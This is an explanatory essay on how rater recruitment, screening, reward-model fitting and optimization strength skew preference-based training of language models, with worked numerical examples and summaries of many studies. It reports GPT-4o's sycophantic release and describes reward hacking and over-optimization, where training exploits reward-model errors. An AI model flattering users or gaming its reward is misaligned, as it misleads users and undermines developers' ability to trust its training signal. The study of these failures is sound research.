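OpenAI didn't say what share of users give feedback or how they differ from the rest. Such differences can make the feedback misleading. Suppose a million users receive a flattering response, which 300,000 of them like and 700,000 dislike. If 2% of those who like it click thumbs-up and 0.5% of those who dislike it click thumbs-down, the company receives 6,000 positive and 3,500 negative clicks. Approval appears to be 63% when it's really 30%. By Meng's formula, the 9,500 clicks estimate approval about as accurately as a random sample of two users.

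Another possible explanation is that most people enjoy agreement in the moment and regret it later, in which case even a random sample of users would have clicked the same way. OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback fits this explanation better. So do its pre-release tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But these tests also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so they can't rule out selection bias.

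A company could separate the two explanations by asking a random sample of users to rate the same responses that others had clicked on. If the sample liked flattery much less than the clickers, selection would be part of the problem. If it liked flattery just as much, the company could ask the same people again a week later to see whether their ratings changed. The distinction matters because better sampling would fix only the selection problem.

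*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes a comment by Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI and thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Both can be right, because a click can be good evidence of a fault in one response but poor evidence of what users in general want.

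Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because the user tests looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to give more weight to such testers. It also plans, in some cases, to let users who want to give feedback try a model before its release. That may catch obvious faults, but people who sign up to test a chatbot are also a self-selected group and probably unusually enthusiastic.

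### Does screening remove noise or people?

Developers have good reason to screen raters, because some people click at random to finish sooner and others misunderstand the task. How screening affects the representativeness of the raters depends on what the screening test measures.

Suppose each applicant judges ten test items and must match the developer's researchers on at least seven. If one response in each item contains an obvious arithmetic mistake, people who prefer blunt advice and people who prefer hints should pass equally often, so the test removes careless applicants without changing the mix of tastes. Now suppose the items are matters of opinion, and applicants who prefer blunt advice agree with the researchers 70% of the time, while those who prefer hints agree 50% of the time. About 65% of those who prefer blunt advice pass, but only 17% of those who prefer hints. If 52% of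 applicants prefer blunt advice, about 80% of those hired will. The raters will also agree with one another more often, which the developer could mistake for better data.

Testing whether raters are consistent with themselves seems safer, because nobody has to share the researchers' opinions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues examined this kind of screening in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, using the PluriHarms ratings. They had three language models sort the prompts into harm themes such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they then calculated

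inconsistency = (variance of her ratings within the theme) / (expected variance in random groups of her ratings)

A value near 0 means she rates all prompts on a theme alike, and a value near 1 means her ratings vary as much within the theme as across a random selection of prompts.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings averaging 13.2 points higher than those of the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that difference, or 6.6 points. The abstract mistakenly presents the full difference as the effect of removing inconsistent raters.

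The published figure of 18.6% for flipped verdicts also needs a correction. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Filtering out the inconsistent half of the raters changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts, or about 11%, compared with drawing from all raters. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the 17 and the 11.

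Even 11% is probably more than in an ordinary dataset, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts for PluriHarms. They took 64% of the prompts from the middle of the range between harmless and harmful, where a small shift in ratings can easily move a prompt across the threshold of 50.

Some of the inconsistency is noise. In PRISM, one person rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, one rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across pairs of prompts treated as equivalent, about 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points, but there were only three pairs, and a single researcher decided they were equivalent.

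The filter that changed the verdicts, however, used the variance within themes, which can penalize careful judgment. In a study with two themes, weapons and medicine, each with five harmless and five dangerous prompts, one rater might give 80 to every weapons prompt and 20 to every medicine prompt. Her ratings don't vary within either theme, so her inconsistency is 0. Another might give 20 to every harmless prompt and 80 to every dangerous one. Her ratings vary as much within each theme as overall, so her inconsistency is about 1, the value expected of someone whose answers have nothing to do with the theme. The filter would remove the second rater first, though most people would say she did the better job.

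This could also help explain why the less consistent raters were more permissive, since people who judge each request on its merits may find more of them harmless. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test this. Another possible explanation is that careless answers tend towards the middle of the scale, which would lower the average if attentive raters mostly give high scores. In that case, the filter would remove a real distortion. The difference in averages alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it rules out noise that averages out to zero.

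The filter would change the panel's opinions by removing more of the permissive raters, but it doesn't appear to remove a particular demographic group. Age, education, income, race and political views explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. A developer who compared the panel with census figures before and after filtering therefore wouldn't notice the change in opinions.

Removing a rater entirely is also imprecise, because someone who seems inconsistent about privacy may be quite consistent about self-harm. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between raters account for only about 11% of the variation in inconsistency that personal traits don't explain, while differences between themes account for about half.

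A better test is to show raters some of the same prompts again after a few weeks. Someone with a stable permissive view will give a low score both times, while someone who clicks at random won't. The developer can then give less weight to the unstable answers without discarding the rater's other answers. However, the repeated prompts take the place of new ones. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checks of this kind, but leave open whether using them to filter or reweight answers produces better reward models.

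## How the sample of raters becomes a reward function

Recruitment and screening determine whose choices a developer collects. The developer then fits a reward model to those choices, and the model gives each response a single score. When raters disagree, the worse response can score higher even if the raters match the population perfectly.

### One reward for two kinds of rater

Take the user whose friend owes $200 again, but let people care to different degrees. 60% of the population prefer the advice to ask for the money (A), and to each of them A is worth 2 points more than the hint (B). The other 40% prefer B by 4 points. Everyone chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to their own difference in value, so people who care less waver more:

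- Someone in the larger group picks A 88.1% of the time.
- Someone in the smaller group picks A 1.8% of the time.
- If everybody answers equally often, A's share of all the choices is 0.6 × 88.1% + 0.4 × 1.8% = 53.6%.

The fit depends only on this pooled share. If a share s of the comparisons went to A and the reward model gives A a probability p, the average penalty is −s log p − (1 − s) log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = s. The fitted reward difference is therefore log(0.536 / 0.464), or 0.14 in favour of A. But the average difference in value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4, which favours B. The whole population took part, so sampling can't have caused the mistake.

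This happens because choice probabilities level off as people care more. Someone who prefers B by 4 points picks it 98.2% of the time, and someone who prefers it by 8 points picks it 99.97% of the time. If the smaller group cared twice as much, the average difference would go from −0.4 to −2, but A's share would only fall from 53.6% to 52.9%. Choices reflect how much people care more accurately when preferences are weak. If all the differences were a tenth as large, A's share would be 49.0% and the fit would correctly favour B. How often raters choose against their favourite indicates how strongly they prefer it, so raters who always pick their favourite don't provide that information.

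Now let the developer recruit a sample in which only half the raters prefer A:

| Raters who prefer A | Average difference in value, A minus B | A's share of choices | Fitted reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.0 | 44.9% | −0.20 |
| 60% (the population) | −0.4 | 53.6% | +0.14 |
| 70% | +0.2 | 62.2% | +0.50 |

The unrepresentative sample gives the right answer because its error happens to offset the error from combining the raters' judgments. Reweighting the raters to match the population would make the answer wrong again.

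The sampling problem is the difference between the reward fitted to the sample (−0.20) and the reward that everybody's choices would give (+0.14). The combination problem is the difference between that second reward and the average value (−0.4). The fitted reward ranks A higher when more than 55.9% of raters prefer it, but A is better on average only when more than 66.7% do. Between those two percentages, the fitted reward wrongly ranks A higher, however good the sample is.

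More raters can make the outcome worse. If 40 randomly drawn raters each make many comparisons, there is about a 31% chance that at most 22 of them prefer A, in which case the fitted reward function favours B. With 1,000 raters, the chance that it favours B is below 1%, so the developer almost always ends up with A.

Unequal workloads shift the fit in the same way as an unrepresentative sample. If 60% of the raters prefer A, but each rater who prefers B makes 50% more comparisons than each rater who prefers A, the fitted difference is −0.20, as in the table's first row.

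### Which responses compete

With three or more responses, the result also depends on which ones the developer shows raters. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, as does an ordinary reward model. A response's Borda count is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a competing response sampled the same way as in the dataset.

In one of their examples, half the raters value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so response 2 is best. If responses 1 and 2 appear equally often in the dataset, DPO ranks response 2 first when response 3 makes up 2% of the responses, but ranks response 1 first when it makes up 4%. Raters choose responses 1 and 2 almost equally often when comparing the two, but they choose response 1 over response 3 57% of the time and response 2 over response 3 only 52%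 of the time. Each extra appearance of response 3 therefore helps response 1, even though no rater likes response 3 best. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't change this.

Borda counts can also rank a mediocre option first. In another example from the paper, a third of raters value a long summary at 4 and a medium one at 1, another third value a short summary at 4 and a medium one at 1, and the rest value only the medium one, at 1. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. But the medium summary beats each of the others in 50.3% of choices, so DPO ranks it first. Maximising the average would favour the long and short summaries instead, though someone who thinks a policy should avoid responses that two thirds of people find worthless might be content with DPO's ranking.

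Shirali and colleagues tested how common such reversals might be, using 1,519 questions from 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They estimated how much different groups valued each answer option, then varied how often each option served as a competitor. The ranking changed for 306 questions, about 20%, and the top option changed for 136. In half of the cases, moving less than a quarter of the probability from one option to another was enough. Because the values came from a statistical model of the survey answers, the test shows how easily realistic disagreement produces reversals but doesn't measure how often they happen in preference training.

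### Responses that hide disagreement

Raters can reveal a preference only between responses they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the responses on offer are secular, both kinds of rater choose by tone or length. Their choices may agree, and then the dataset doesn't show that they wanted different replies, even if the sample of raters represents the population perfectly.

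The paper reports a survey of 15,000 people that measured how serious this is. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. The researchers had selected three of the four to express different values, with some more secular or traditional and others more focused on self-expression or security. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers were on the secular and self-expressive side, a range that covers only 41% of the participants' preferences.

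Drawing several responses from the same model doesn't add much variety. On average, 15% of sets of four contained at least one traditional response, and 30% contained at least one that stressed security. The researchers then asked a model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the figures to 60% and 53%, although the instruction didn't name any particular values.

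They also trained models on the prompts from PRISM to teach each of the four values in turn. With ordinary responses, the fine-tuned models beat the original model only about as often as chance, even when the responses came from 21 different models. With more varied responses from a single model, they won roughly 70 to 90% of the time. A GPT-4o judge labeled the training data by picking whichever response better expressed the chosen value, and the same judge scored the results. Only the responses changed between tests, so they account for the difference in win rates. But the judge considered only one value at a time. Real raters care about many things at once and would probably teach these values less effectively.

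The Community Alignment dataset uses this kind of sampling with human raters. In the first turn of each conversation, raters chose among three deliberately varied responses and one ordinary response from Llama, Meta's language model. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinion splits on them. In PRISM, only one person judged the responses to each prompt.

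Varied responses still leave the problem with Borda counts, because the pooled ranking depends on which responses are compared. They are most useful to a developer who records which rater made each choice, because pooling all the choices into a single reward erases the disagreement that varied responses bring out.

### The worst case

How much can a population lose in this way? Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by an alignment method's distortion:

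distortion = (average utility of the best policy) / (average utility of the trained policy)

Distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations, with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get, on average, half the value they could have had. Each person values every response between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability σ(b × difference in value), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the Bradley–Terry curve and b measures how decisive people are. The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the penalty of that name in policy training. If people pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, b is about 4.6.

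When each person supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b / 4) / (σ(b) − 1/2)

This is 1.08 for b = 1 and 2.34 for b = 4.6, and it approaches b/2 as b grows. So more decisive people are harder to serve, because it is harder to infer from their choices how much they care.

The proof uses a population in which every response beats every other half the time. Suppose b is 4 and 1% of people value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 99% value the special response at 0 and each of the others at about 0.005. The strong preference of the 1% then exactly offsets the weak opposite preference of the 99%. The special response has an average value of 0.01, about twice that of any other, but it can't be identified from the data. If there are many responses, a method that has to guess will nearly always miss it.

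Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit exactly. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, averaged over the population, and it does this without fitting a reward. Such a policy at least ties with the policy that has the highest average utility, and the shape of the Bradley–Terry curve limits how far its own average utility can fall below that. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the guarantee still holds under the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, provided the policy is compared with policies that move no further.

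Nash learning can pick the response with the lower average value even though its guarantee is optimal. With only two responses and no penalty, it always picks the one that wins more often, so in the $200 example it picks A. If the larger group values A at 0.5 and B at 0, and the smaller group values A at 0 and B at 1, then b = 4 reproduces the choice probabilities in that example. B is worth 0.4 on average and A is worth 0.3. The ratio is 1.33, well within the limit of 2.07 for b = 4.

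RLHF and DPO have weaker guarantees:

| Method | Distortion for large b, free choice of policy | Distortion when the policy must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About b/2 | About b/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about b and b²/4 | Can grow exponentially with b, or without any limit if the pairs are chosen badly |

The exponential loss arises when the dataset and the starting model favour different responses. Suppose b is 10 and there are three responses, X, Y and Z. Three people in 10,000 value Y at 1 and the other two responses at 0. Everyone else values Z at 1, X at 0.1 and Y at 0. If nearly all the comparisons are between Z and either X or Y, then Y wins about 3.5 times in 10,000, mostly because of the few people who value it, and X wins about 2.7 times. Y therefore gets a higher reward than X. This would be harmless if the policy could give Z. But if the starting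 model almost never writes Z and the policy has to stay close to that model, the policy is left with X and Y. Training picks Y, whose average value is about 1/330 of X's.

Nash learning avoids this problem because it compares X with Y directly. The reward model gives each response a single score, and the same scores have to fit all three pairs, so fitting the common pairs makes the model less accurate on the rare one.

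Such a population is very unlikely, and b = 10 makes people far more decisive than they usually are. The example also requires the compared responses to come from a very different source than the starting model. Developers often draw both responses from the model they are training, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. Their result matters more for a developer who reuses a public dataset of other models' responses. They also raise the concern for Chatbot Arena, which fits the same kind of Bradley–Terry model and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

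The case without any limit requires pairs in which the choice of one response affects the choice of the other, and negatively correlated sampling creates such pairs on purpose. The theorem concerns the worst possible combination of pairs and populations, so a reward model trained on Community Alignment would not necessarily serve people badly. But the presence of such pairs is a reason to test pooled training on this kind of data before relying on it.

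### Knowing who made each choice

The developer in the $200 example can't detect the mistake from anonymous data. A 53.6% share for A could come from two camps with strong and opposite views, or from a population in which everybody prefers A by 0.14 points. B is better in the first case and A in the second, but the comparisons look the same. Shirali and colleagues prove in general that nobody can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons.

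A second answer from each rater helps distinguish a mild preference shared by everyone from a split between two camps. If everyone mildly prefers A and answers the same question twice, with independent random variation each time, about 29% will choose A both times. With two camps, 47% would, because the same people keep choosing A. Developers can therefore use linked answers from the same rater to see how much raters differ, even if they know nothing else about them. The two answers can concern different prompts, since a model can learn from many linked pairs how raters' answers to different questions are correlated. Any dataset with rater IDs and several comparisons per person contains such pairs.

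Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. Ordinary DPO treats the population as if everyone had the average difference in reward, d. The corrected version uses

share who choose A ≈ σ(d) + ½ × σ″(d) × (variance of the difference between raters)

where σ″ measures how sharply the curve bends. In the $200 example d is −0.4, and ordinary DPO would expect such a population to choose A 40% of the time. Because the real share is 53.6%, it wrongly concludes that d is positive. With the true variance, the corrected formula predicts 61%. That is closer but too high, so the correction is rough when camps are this far apart. It worked better in a simulation with three equally large groups of raters. There, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the same two regions as the best policy did.

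Getting the average exactly right takes much more information. Suppose a representative of every type of rater judges every pair. In the $200 example, a panel of five would have three members who prefer A by 2 points and two who prefer B by 4. The odds of a unanimous choice of A over a unanimous choice of B are e^(2 + 2 + 2 − 4 − 4) = e^(−2). Unanimous panels therefore choose B about seven times as often as A, which is the right answer because the exponent is exactly five times the average difference. Training with a loss that uses only unanimous panels will produce the best policy, given enough data.

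But these panels are unanimous only about once in 540 times, so the developer would throw away about 539 of every 540 panels it paid for. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable for methods like DPO that train the policy directly on comparisons. With more than three types of rater, any loss function for such a method that reliably finds the best policy eventually has to ignore every comparison on which the types disagree.

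They tried the unanimity rule on Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types of rater who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9%, and the directly trained policy's rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. However, the researchers simulated new answers for each pair until all three types agreed, so the rule always had enough data. With human raters, the same gain would have required far more labels than the ordinary method. As a practical alternative, they suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and using the average to relabel the data for DPO. This uses every comparison, but the developer has to know the types and train several models.

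If a developer knows which groups users belong to, it can also train one policy that responds differently depending on a user's groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to do this for overlapping groups, such as older people and parents, and gives every group the optimal distortion guarantee at once. When nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, the distortion for that group approaches 1.

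Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, with one simulated comparison per person. For the worst-served of six groups, the distortion was 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning, which trains a single policy for everyone, left the worst-served group worse off than no training. The researchers picked the groups by judgment after looking at part of the data, which may make their method look somewhat better than it is. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than choosing among a language model's possible responses.

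### Experiments that changed the raters or their labels

Few experiments have retrained a language model with different raters. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) took an early step by testing whether a reward model fitted to single judgments reflects the wider public. They used a small public reward model and 150 pairs of responses from six datasets. Three people estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each response, and the researchers compared the average estimate with the model's prediction.

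The correlation was 0.80 on the 44 pairs whose prompt had one correct answer, but only 0.57 on the 106 pairs whose prompt had several valid answers. This gap is to be expected if most pairs get a single judgment, because the fitted model can then learn how opinion splits only by generalising from similar pairs.

The researchers then had Llama-3 70B judge each training pair ten times. They used the votes to set a margin m, which was 1 if all ten agreed and 0 if they split evenly. The new penalty was −log σ(reward of the chosen response − reward of the other − m), which pushes rewards further apart when the votes are lopsided. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several valid answers and barely changed on other prompts. With 106 pairs, a correlation of this size is typically off by about 0.07, so the improvement is suggestive at best. The method is also limited because all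 ten votes came from one model rather than ten people, and the benchmark relied on three people's guesses about everyone else.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues varied the human raters in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.

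The researchers trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters with DPO on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the results:

| Raters compared | Quality scored | Average difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

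All three differences were statistically significant. Each group supplied the same number of ratings, so dataset size doesn't explain the differences. They are fairly small, perhaps because members of the same group often disagreed with each other.

The rule for combining ratings made a bigger difference. About three people rated each response on average, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. Compared with the untrained model, training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, training on the average rating by 0.229, and training on a majority vote by 0.158. Keeping only responses on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039. The vote more likely did worse because it discards how strongly the minority felt, which an average on a five-point scale partly keeps, than because it leaves fewer labels. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many labels as a vote, which could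 explain part of the difference, but averaging also leaves only one label per response.

In this study, switching from a majority vote to an average changed toxicity by 0.071, twice as much as switching from male to female raters. That ratio may not hold elsewhere, because the study compared only broad groups, used prompts about a single subject, and did not vary the number of raters.

Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's scores against human experts and found 85% agreement, but they didn't ask each group of raters to judge the model trained on its ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the model trained on conservatives' ratings lower on emotional awareness, though conservatives might have found it the more emotionally aware of the two.

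## How training enlarges errors in the reward function

After building the reward model, the developer trains the policy against it. This can turn a small error in the reward into a large change in what the assistant tells users, because training makes the policy give the higher-reward response much more often than the raters chose it. Training also searches through many possible responses, so it tends to find those the reward model overrates.

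### How β enlarges a small difference

For two responses, the formula for the best policy that DPO relies on becomes

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The higher the β in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, the larger the gain in reward needed to justify moving away from the starting model.

Suppose this time that 48% of the population would prefer to advise the user whose friend owes $200 to ask for the money (A), and 52% would prefer the hint (B). The developer asks 40 randomly chosen people, and 22 of them, or 55%, prefer A. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward for A minus the reward for B is −0.08 for the population and +0.20 for the sample. If β is 0.1 and the starting model gives A and B equally often, training on the population's reward would produce a policy that gives A 31% of the time, while training on the sample's reward produces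 one that gives A 88% of the time. Training has enlarged a sampling error of 7 percentage points into an error of 57 points in how often the assistant gives A.

Training on the sample's reward stops at 88% because of the penalty. Moving from 50% to 88% raises the average reward by 0.077 and the penalty by 0.033. Going to 100% would raise the reward by another 0.024 but the penalty by another 0.036.

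| β | Share of A under the population's reward | Share of A under the sample's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 88% |
| 0.01 | 0.03% | Over 99.99% |

According to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. An experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) used 0.005. These values are hard to compare across projects because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

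A seven-point error is ordinary for 40 independent raters, since their standard error here is 7.9 points. In about three quarters of such samples, between 16 and 22 people prefer A, and the trained policy then gives A from 2% to 88% of the time. Even with 1,000 raters, an error of one standard error leads the policy to give A 19% or 46% of the time, depending on the direction of the error. A reward model pools evidence from similar prompts, which reduces chance errors on a single prompt but doesn't correct for a taste that the 40 raters happen to share.

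Training enlarges errors most when preferences are almost evenly split. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response, each percentage point of error in the raters' answers then moves the policy by up to 1/β points, or ten points when β is 0.1. With the same β, if 80% of the population prefer A but only 73% of the sample do, the policy gives A more than 99.9% of the time whichever figure it learns from, so the error makes no visible difference. Near an even split, the error also does little harm if everyone cares equally about which response they get. In the $200 example, 48.5% of people get the response they prefer, compared with 50.8% under the population's reward.

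### Selection among errors

So far we have considered only two responses, but a language model can write an enormous number. The one with the highest estimated reward is usually overrated, just like a policy that wins on a sample.

Suppose the assistant writes 100 equally good responses, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and follow a normal distribution. The response with the highest estimate is then overrated by 2.5 standard deviations on average, although a typical response isn't overrated. With 10,000 responses, the average overestimate is 3.9 standard deviations. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the average overestimate for the highest-rated of K responses is at most √(2v × log K), where v is the variance of the errors. This limit holds when extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. Because it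 depends on the logarithm of K, the overestimate grows only slowly as the assistant writes more responses.

This overestimation alone wouldn't make training harmful. If true quality and the errors are both normal and vary equally, half of the top-scoring response's apparent advantage is real. The highest-scoring of 100 responses would appear to be 3.5 standard deviations of true quality above average and would actually be 1.8 above. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that under these assumptions true quality keeps rising with estimated quality, however far the search goes.

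Training can lower true quality if the reward model's largest errors are on responses that the starting model rarely writes. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses, where the worst gets the highest reward but makes up only 2% of the starting model's output. Reward and quality are positively correlated across that output, so the reward model would look useful in a test on ordinary responses, even though training with it makes the worst response common.

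*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives another small example, in which the reward function overrates some rare, poor responses. As training on it gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to about 0.40. With a second reward function, whose largest error is the same size but is on a response that is already common, the true reward falls from the start. A developer therefore can't tell from the size of the largest error how much optimization is safe.

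### Shared errors and random errors

One defence is to train several reward models and average their scores. This reduces errors that arise at random in fitting, for example from a network's initial weights or the order of the data, because they differ between models and partly cancel. It does not remove errors that come from the raters, which are the same in every model fitted to their choices. If 55% of the sample prefer A when only 48% of the population do, ten reward models trained on that sample will all tend to favour A.

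Afrin and Shihab express this as

variance of the average's error = variance of the shared error + (variance of each model's own error) / J

where J is the number of models. Suppose both kinds of error have a standard deviation of 1, and there are again 100 equally good responses. With one reward model, the top response is overrated by 3.5 on average. Averaging ten models reduces this to 2.6, but no number of models brings it below 2.5.

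Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal the shared error either. Afrin and Shihab prove that the models' scores alone can't identify it, because a response that every model overrates by one point gets the same scores as a response that really is one point better. The developer needs other evidence, such as judgments from people who were not in the original sample.

Fitting each reward model to different raters doesn't make the sample more accurate. Suppose a developer divides the 40 raters into four groups of ten and fits a reward model to each. On an evenly split question, each group's share has a typical error of 16 points, and the average of the four has a typical error of 8 points, the same as for all 40 raters together. The differences between the four models do indicate how large the sampling error is, but they don't indicate selection bias, since all four groups come from the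 same pool.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that averaging several reward models reduced over-optimization, especially when the models had different pretraining and not just different fine-tuning. Some over-optimization remained because all the models made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model on the combined verdicts of several evaluator models. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but after long training it kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell. Those evaluators weren't copies of one another, so using different models doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ.

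### Measurements of over-optimization

Over-optimization means training so hard against an estimated reward that the true reward falls. Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022. Human judgments were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

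They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. With both, the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, the curves were close to

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

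where a and b depend on the reward model, its data and the method. The first formula peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, so going twice as far as the best point wipes out the entire gain. The researchers fitted it on values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

More data gave higher gold scores and less over-optimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve the gold score at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. DPO drops the separate reward model but still over-optimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement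 learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Later work confirms the pattern with newer models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three kinds of reward model in best-of-n sampling, with n up to 405. Of the three, the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave the highest scores to the responses it chose, but a separate gold model scored those responses lowest.

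The most useful recent result for planning a dataset is that the gains from adding comparisons grow slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each dataset, they found the highest gold score that optimization reached before over-optimization set in. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that range. The pattern held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted the growth almost as well, but M and √M fitted it much worse.

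Their explanation is again based on selection. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about how good any other response is. The best of 2M random responses is better than average by an amount that grows like √(log M). Their theory also implies that the KL distance a developer can safely allow grows like log M, so doubling the number of comparisons increases that distance by only about 0.7 nats.

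All these measurements of over-optimization used a single gold model to stand in for the public. Collecting more comparisons from that model is like collecting more answers from one perfectly typical person, so the experiments measure how training exploits errors in fitting, without any sampling error or selection bias among raters. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the labels and what people really want would be a further source of over-optimization. With human raters, the true reward could peak earlier and lower than these curves suggest, and extra comparisons from the same people would do little to prevent it.

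### Preference collapse

Raising β makes training enlarge the sample's errors less, but it also gives more weight to the starting model, which has biases of its own. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed that relying on the starting model in this way can distort the outcome even if the reward represents people's preferences perfectly.

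With β = 1 and an indifferent starting model, the policy gives A exactly as often as people prefer it. But if the starting model gives A 99% of the time and 48% of people prefer A, training lowers A's share only to 98.9%. The 52% who prefer B almost never see it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse, meaning that the policy virtually ignores some people's preferences. They define it in terms of minorities, but here it affects a majority.

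They found such lopsided starting points in two language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. When they drew two responses to the same prompt, one was often vastly more probable than the other under the starting model. Length may be part of the reason, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments. If each has a 50% chance, a response with 20 more of them is about a million times less probable. At β = 0.1, an 80% majority would have to prefer the longer response to cancel this out.

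Comparing two exact texts probably exaggerates how much opinion disappears. The assistant can use thousands of wordings to recommend dropping a hint, and users care about how often it gives that advice, whatever the wording.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, −log π(response), which makes the best policy proportional to e^r. With two responses, the policy then gives A as often as the reward model predicts that people prefer it. In the $200 example, it would give A 55% of the time, so the sample's seven-point error would stay the same size.

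The plain version of this method damaged the writing. On OPT-1.3B, perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose to 2,344, compared with 7 under ordinary training. A revised version therefore applied the bonus only to responses to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept a KL-style penalty for the rest. The measure of success was the divergence between the policy's choices and the reward model's predictions, where zero means a perfect match. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. This improvement still left the policy far from matching the reward model's predictions, which are themselves only as representative as the reward model's raters.

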